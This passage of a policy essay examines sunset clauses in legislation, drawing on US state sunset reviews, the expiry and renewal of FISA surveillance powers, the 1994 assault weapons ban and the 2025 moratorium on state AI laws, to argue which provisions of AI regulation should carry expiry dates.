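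Companies may also invest less in complying with a rule that could soon end. A developer might hire temporary contractors to run its safety tests instead of building a permanent team. But *After the sunset* (2013) finds that a temporary law can have effects after it expires. For example, a developer that has built a system for reporting incidents might keep it.

Finally, legislatures may renew a law without evaluating it. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, argues that sunset clauses harm the political process and lack the benefits their supporters describe. Kysar disputes that they tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

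### Results in US states

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, and most other states followed. These laws typically end a licensing board, agency or statute after four to twelve years unless the legislature renews it. State auditors or legislative staff first review whatever is due to expire, for example by interviewing a board's members and examining its finances and complaint records.

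Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected the results of 505 recent reviews in 11 states. The states ended 104 of the boards and laws they reviewed, or 21%. But 79 of those were in Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11%, and four states ended none.

A sunset review can lead to changes even when it ends in renewal. In a small, unscientific sample of 15 reviews, Baugus and Bose found five renewals without significant changes and seven with significant changes or recommendations for them. Two reviews ended in abolition and one in a postponed decision. A sunset that mostly leads to revision could still be useful for AI, because the aim is usually to update a rule rather than end it.

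Evidence on the wider effects is mixed. Baugus and Bose cite a Nevada study that estimated sunset reviews in Texas saved about $784 million over 27 years and cost about $29 million, but nobody knows what Texas would have spent without the reviews. They also cite Jonathan Waller's comparison of state budgets, which found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

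Quandt and Jones (2026), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, studied whether sunset provisions affected states' economic output from 1963 to 2021. They used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in states that adopted the provisions with changes over the same period in states that had not. By this method, sunset provisions raised output per person by 59.8%, or about $14,000. When they compared single states with weighted combinations of similar states, they found a robust effect only in Tennessee, of about $3,000 per person.

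A 60% gain is hard to believe for laws that mainly require reviews of boards and agencies. In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt gives a lower estimate from the same research, 27% within ten years of adoption, and reports that the effect shrinks further when the poorly matched states are excluded. The study can't support a claim that sunsets make regulation much better. Quandt suggests a more plausible explanation, that early reviews cleared a backlog of low-value agencies and agencies then learned how to survive reviews.

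Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) found that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel's parliament had expired, which contradicts the idea that legislatures almost always renew such laws. Temporary laws had also grown from 3.5% to 15.4% of all new laws there. Some of the laws he studied may have dealt with temporary problems. We can't infer from the expiries in Israel or the renewals in US states how a legislature would treat a rule about a technology that keeps advancing.

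### Surveillance powers and the assault weapons ban

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave US intelligence agencies new surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act. Some of the most controversial ones, including powers to obtain business records and to follow a suspect from phone to phone, were due to expire at the end of 2005. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) reports that Congress extended them at least six times, until June 2015. Some extensions lasted about four years and others only a few weeks or months.

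The renewals did not work well as evaluations. The main public challenge came in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the government was using the business-records power to collect telephone records in bulk. The sunset then gave critics leverage, and the powers lapsed for a day in June 2015 before Congress renewed them with new limits.

They lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress did not renew them. The affected sections went back to their October 2001 wording. Transition clauses let the government keep using the newer powers for investigations that had begun before the deadline.

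Section 702 of the same surveillance law, from 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Every renewal has set a new expiry date, and Congress has generally changed the law through these renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. In 2024, for example, Congress legally required the FBI to follow its internal approval procedures for searching Americans' data. Such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, but other changes could also explain the drop.

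Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008. The immediate cause was a political dispute, not a conclusion that it had stopped working. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats refused to extend it after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026) reports that Trump also tied any extension to an election bill.

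Surveillance continued after that date because a transition rule keeps existing orders in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). In March 2026, a court approved a year of collection, so it can continue until March 2027. If Congress does nothing, the government will then generally need an individual court order for each target.

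In early December Congress had still not renewed Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that supporters wanted to add it to the yearly defence bill, while civil-liberties groups wanted a separate debate and a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' data. Privacy advocates also objected that the outgoing Congress was acting against what midterm voters wanted, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Both sides were bargaining over when and how Congress would vote, as well as over surveillance.

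In 1994, Congress passed an assault weapons ban that would expire after ten years, with no fallback. It expired in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent. Because the ban would end unless Congress renewed it, opponents did not need to pass a repeal.

These cases suggest that a temporary rule's survival depends partly on who wants it renewed, though they can't show how often a temporary AI rule would survive. Intelligence agencies pressed for the surveillance powers for years and still didn't always succeed. An AI safety rule might have no defender as influential, and the companies it burdens would gain if it lapsed. In that respect it is more like the weapons ban.

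### The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

An expiry date can also favour supporters of regulation. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. States would have regained their power to regulate when the moratorium expired.

Senators led by Ted Cruz revised the provision to fit the Senate's budget rules. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that their version involved $500 million in new broadband funding. Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who opposed the ban. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that the compromise would have cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses.

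Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with even Cruz in favor. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium three days later, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* recounts.

#### What the pace of AI implied

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued in the *New York Times* that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year ban. The ban would have kept states from responding to problems nobody had foreseen in 2025. Other opponents pointed to protections states already offered. According to MeriTalk, Blackburn said Congress should not block state laws until it has passed its own, and more than 260 state lawmakers wrote to oppose the ban. Cantwell cited state action on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, according to the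 Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

Supporters of the moratorium worried about the number of different state rules. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals. Fast progress can also support their case, since 50 legislatures may write rules that soon go out of date, and developers would still have to follow all of them. A supporter could add that Congress could have ended the moratorium early.

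That last reply is weak, for the reason Gerry gave. Ending the ban early would have required a new law, which a single chamber or the president could have blocked. Companies content with no rules would have had a strong reason to encourage delay. The worry about outdated state laws is more serious, but a state can amend a bad law at its next session, whereas the ban would by default have lasted until 2035.

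Doubling times can illustrate how little anyone could know about that period. The table extends METR's original doubling time for task length, and its later estimate for the period since 2023, over three lengths of ban:

| Length of ban | Growth at 7 months | Growth at 4.3 months | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 35-fold | 330-fold | 9 |
| 5 years | 380-fold | 16,000-fold | 42 |
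| 10 years | 145,000-fold | 250 million-fold | 1,700 |

When the Senate voted, the best models had a time horizon of a little under two hours. Ten years of growth at the two rates would extend that to about 130 years or 230,000 years of one person's full-time work. Neither result is a sensible forecast. They show only that we can't forecast that far ahead, not how dangerous AI would be in 2035 or how much good state laws would do. Even the five-year compromise was more than five times the 11 months over which an ordinary forecast of time horizons seems reasonable.

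### Pre-emption proposals since 2025

Proposals for federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, have returned with shorter time limits. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft included federal duties. Large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year.

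House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A shorter time limit therefore did not settle the disagreement over what federal law should require in return for preempting state laws.

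The draft would have extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That is about three times as long as its limit on state AI laws would have lasted.

In June 2026, ABC News reported that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump had warned them not to (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By early December, Congress had passed none of these proposals. The main frontier AI bills then under discussion, including a revised one from Trahan, would leave stronger state laws in force (Transformer, *The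 strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

### Which provisions should expire?

Expiry suits provisions that are likely to become outdated and that the legislature can safely lose or replace. Technical definitions and compute thresholds are good candidates, because better training methods or a new kind of model can make them unsuitable within a year or two. But a threshold also determines who has duties under the rest of the law, so it should expire only if the law provides a fallback. If the fallback is the old threshold, nobody has to act. A lower fallback covers more models, which gives developers a reason to want the legislature to decide on a new threshold, but it will also burden some harmless models if the legislature is late.

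Expiry dates suit pre-emption even better, because pre-emption stops states from responding to new evidence, and ending it restores powers they already had. If pre-emption comes with federal duties, those duties should last at least as long, or there could be a period in which neither federal nor state rules apply. A limit of two or three years also forces supporters of pre-emption to show that the federal rules are working before they get more time.

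Incident reporting should have scheduled reviews but no expiry date. Lawmakers need the reports to decide whether the other provisions still make sense, and a gap in reporting would leave them with less evidence just when a renewal was due. The questions on the form can change as AI does, without ending the duty to report. Powers to inspect developers should also be reviewed but not expire. An inspector may need them most when a model behaves unexpectedly, and rebuilding a team of experts after a lapse could take longer than restoring the law.

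The best objection to permanent inspection powers comes from the history of surveillance law. Governments tend to keep such powers, and officials could use them to favour some companies or to obtain users' private conversations. Hamilton wanted regular votes on the army because it was dangerous as well as useful, and the same argument could apply to inspectors with access to the most capable AI models. Scheduled reviews are a weaker check than regular votes because a legislature can ignore them.

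Even so, the lapse of Section 702 over an unrelated appointment shows the risk of making all oversight depend on a timely vote. A legislature can instead make access to a developer's safety tests, security measures and incident records permanent, with a right to appeal to a court, and let access to users' conversations expire after a few years. A transition rule can let inspectors finish investigations they have already begun when that access expires.
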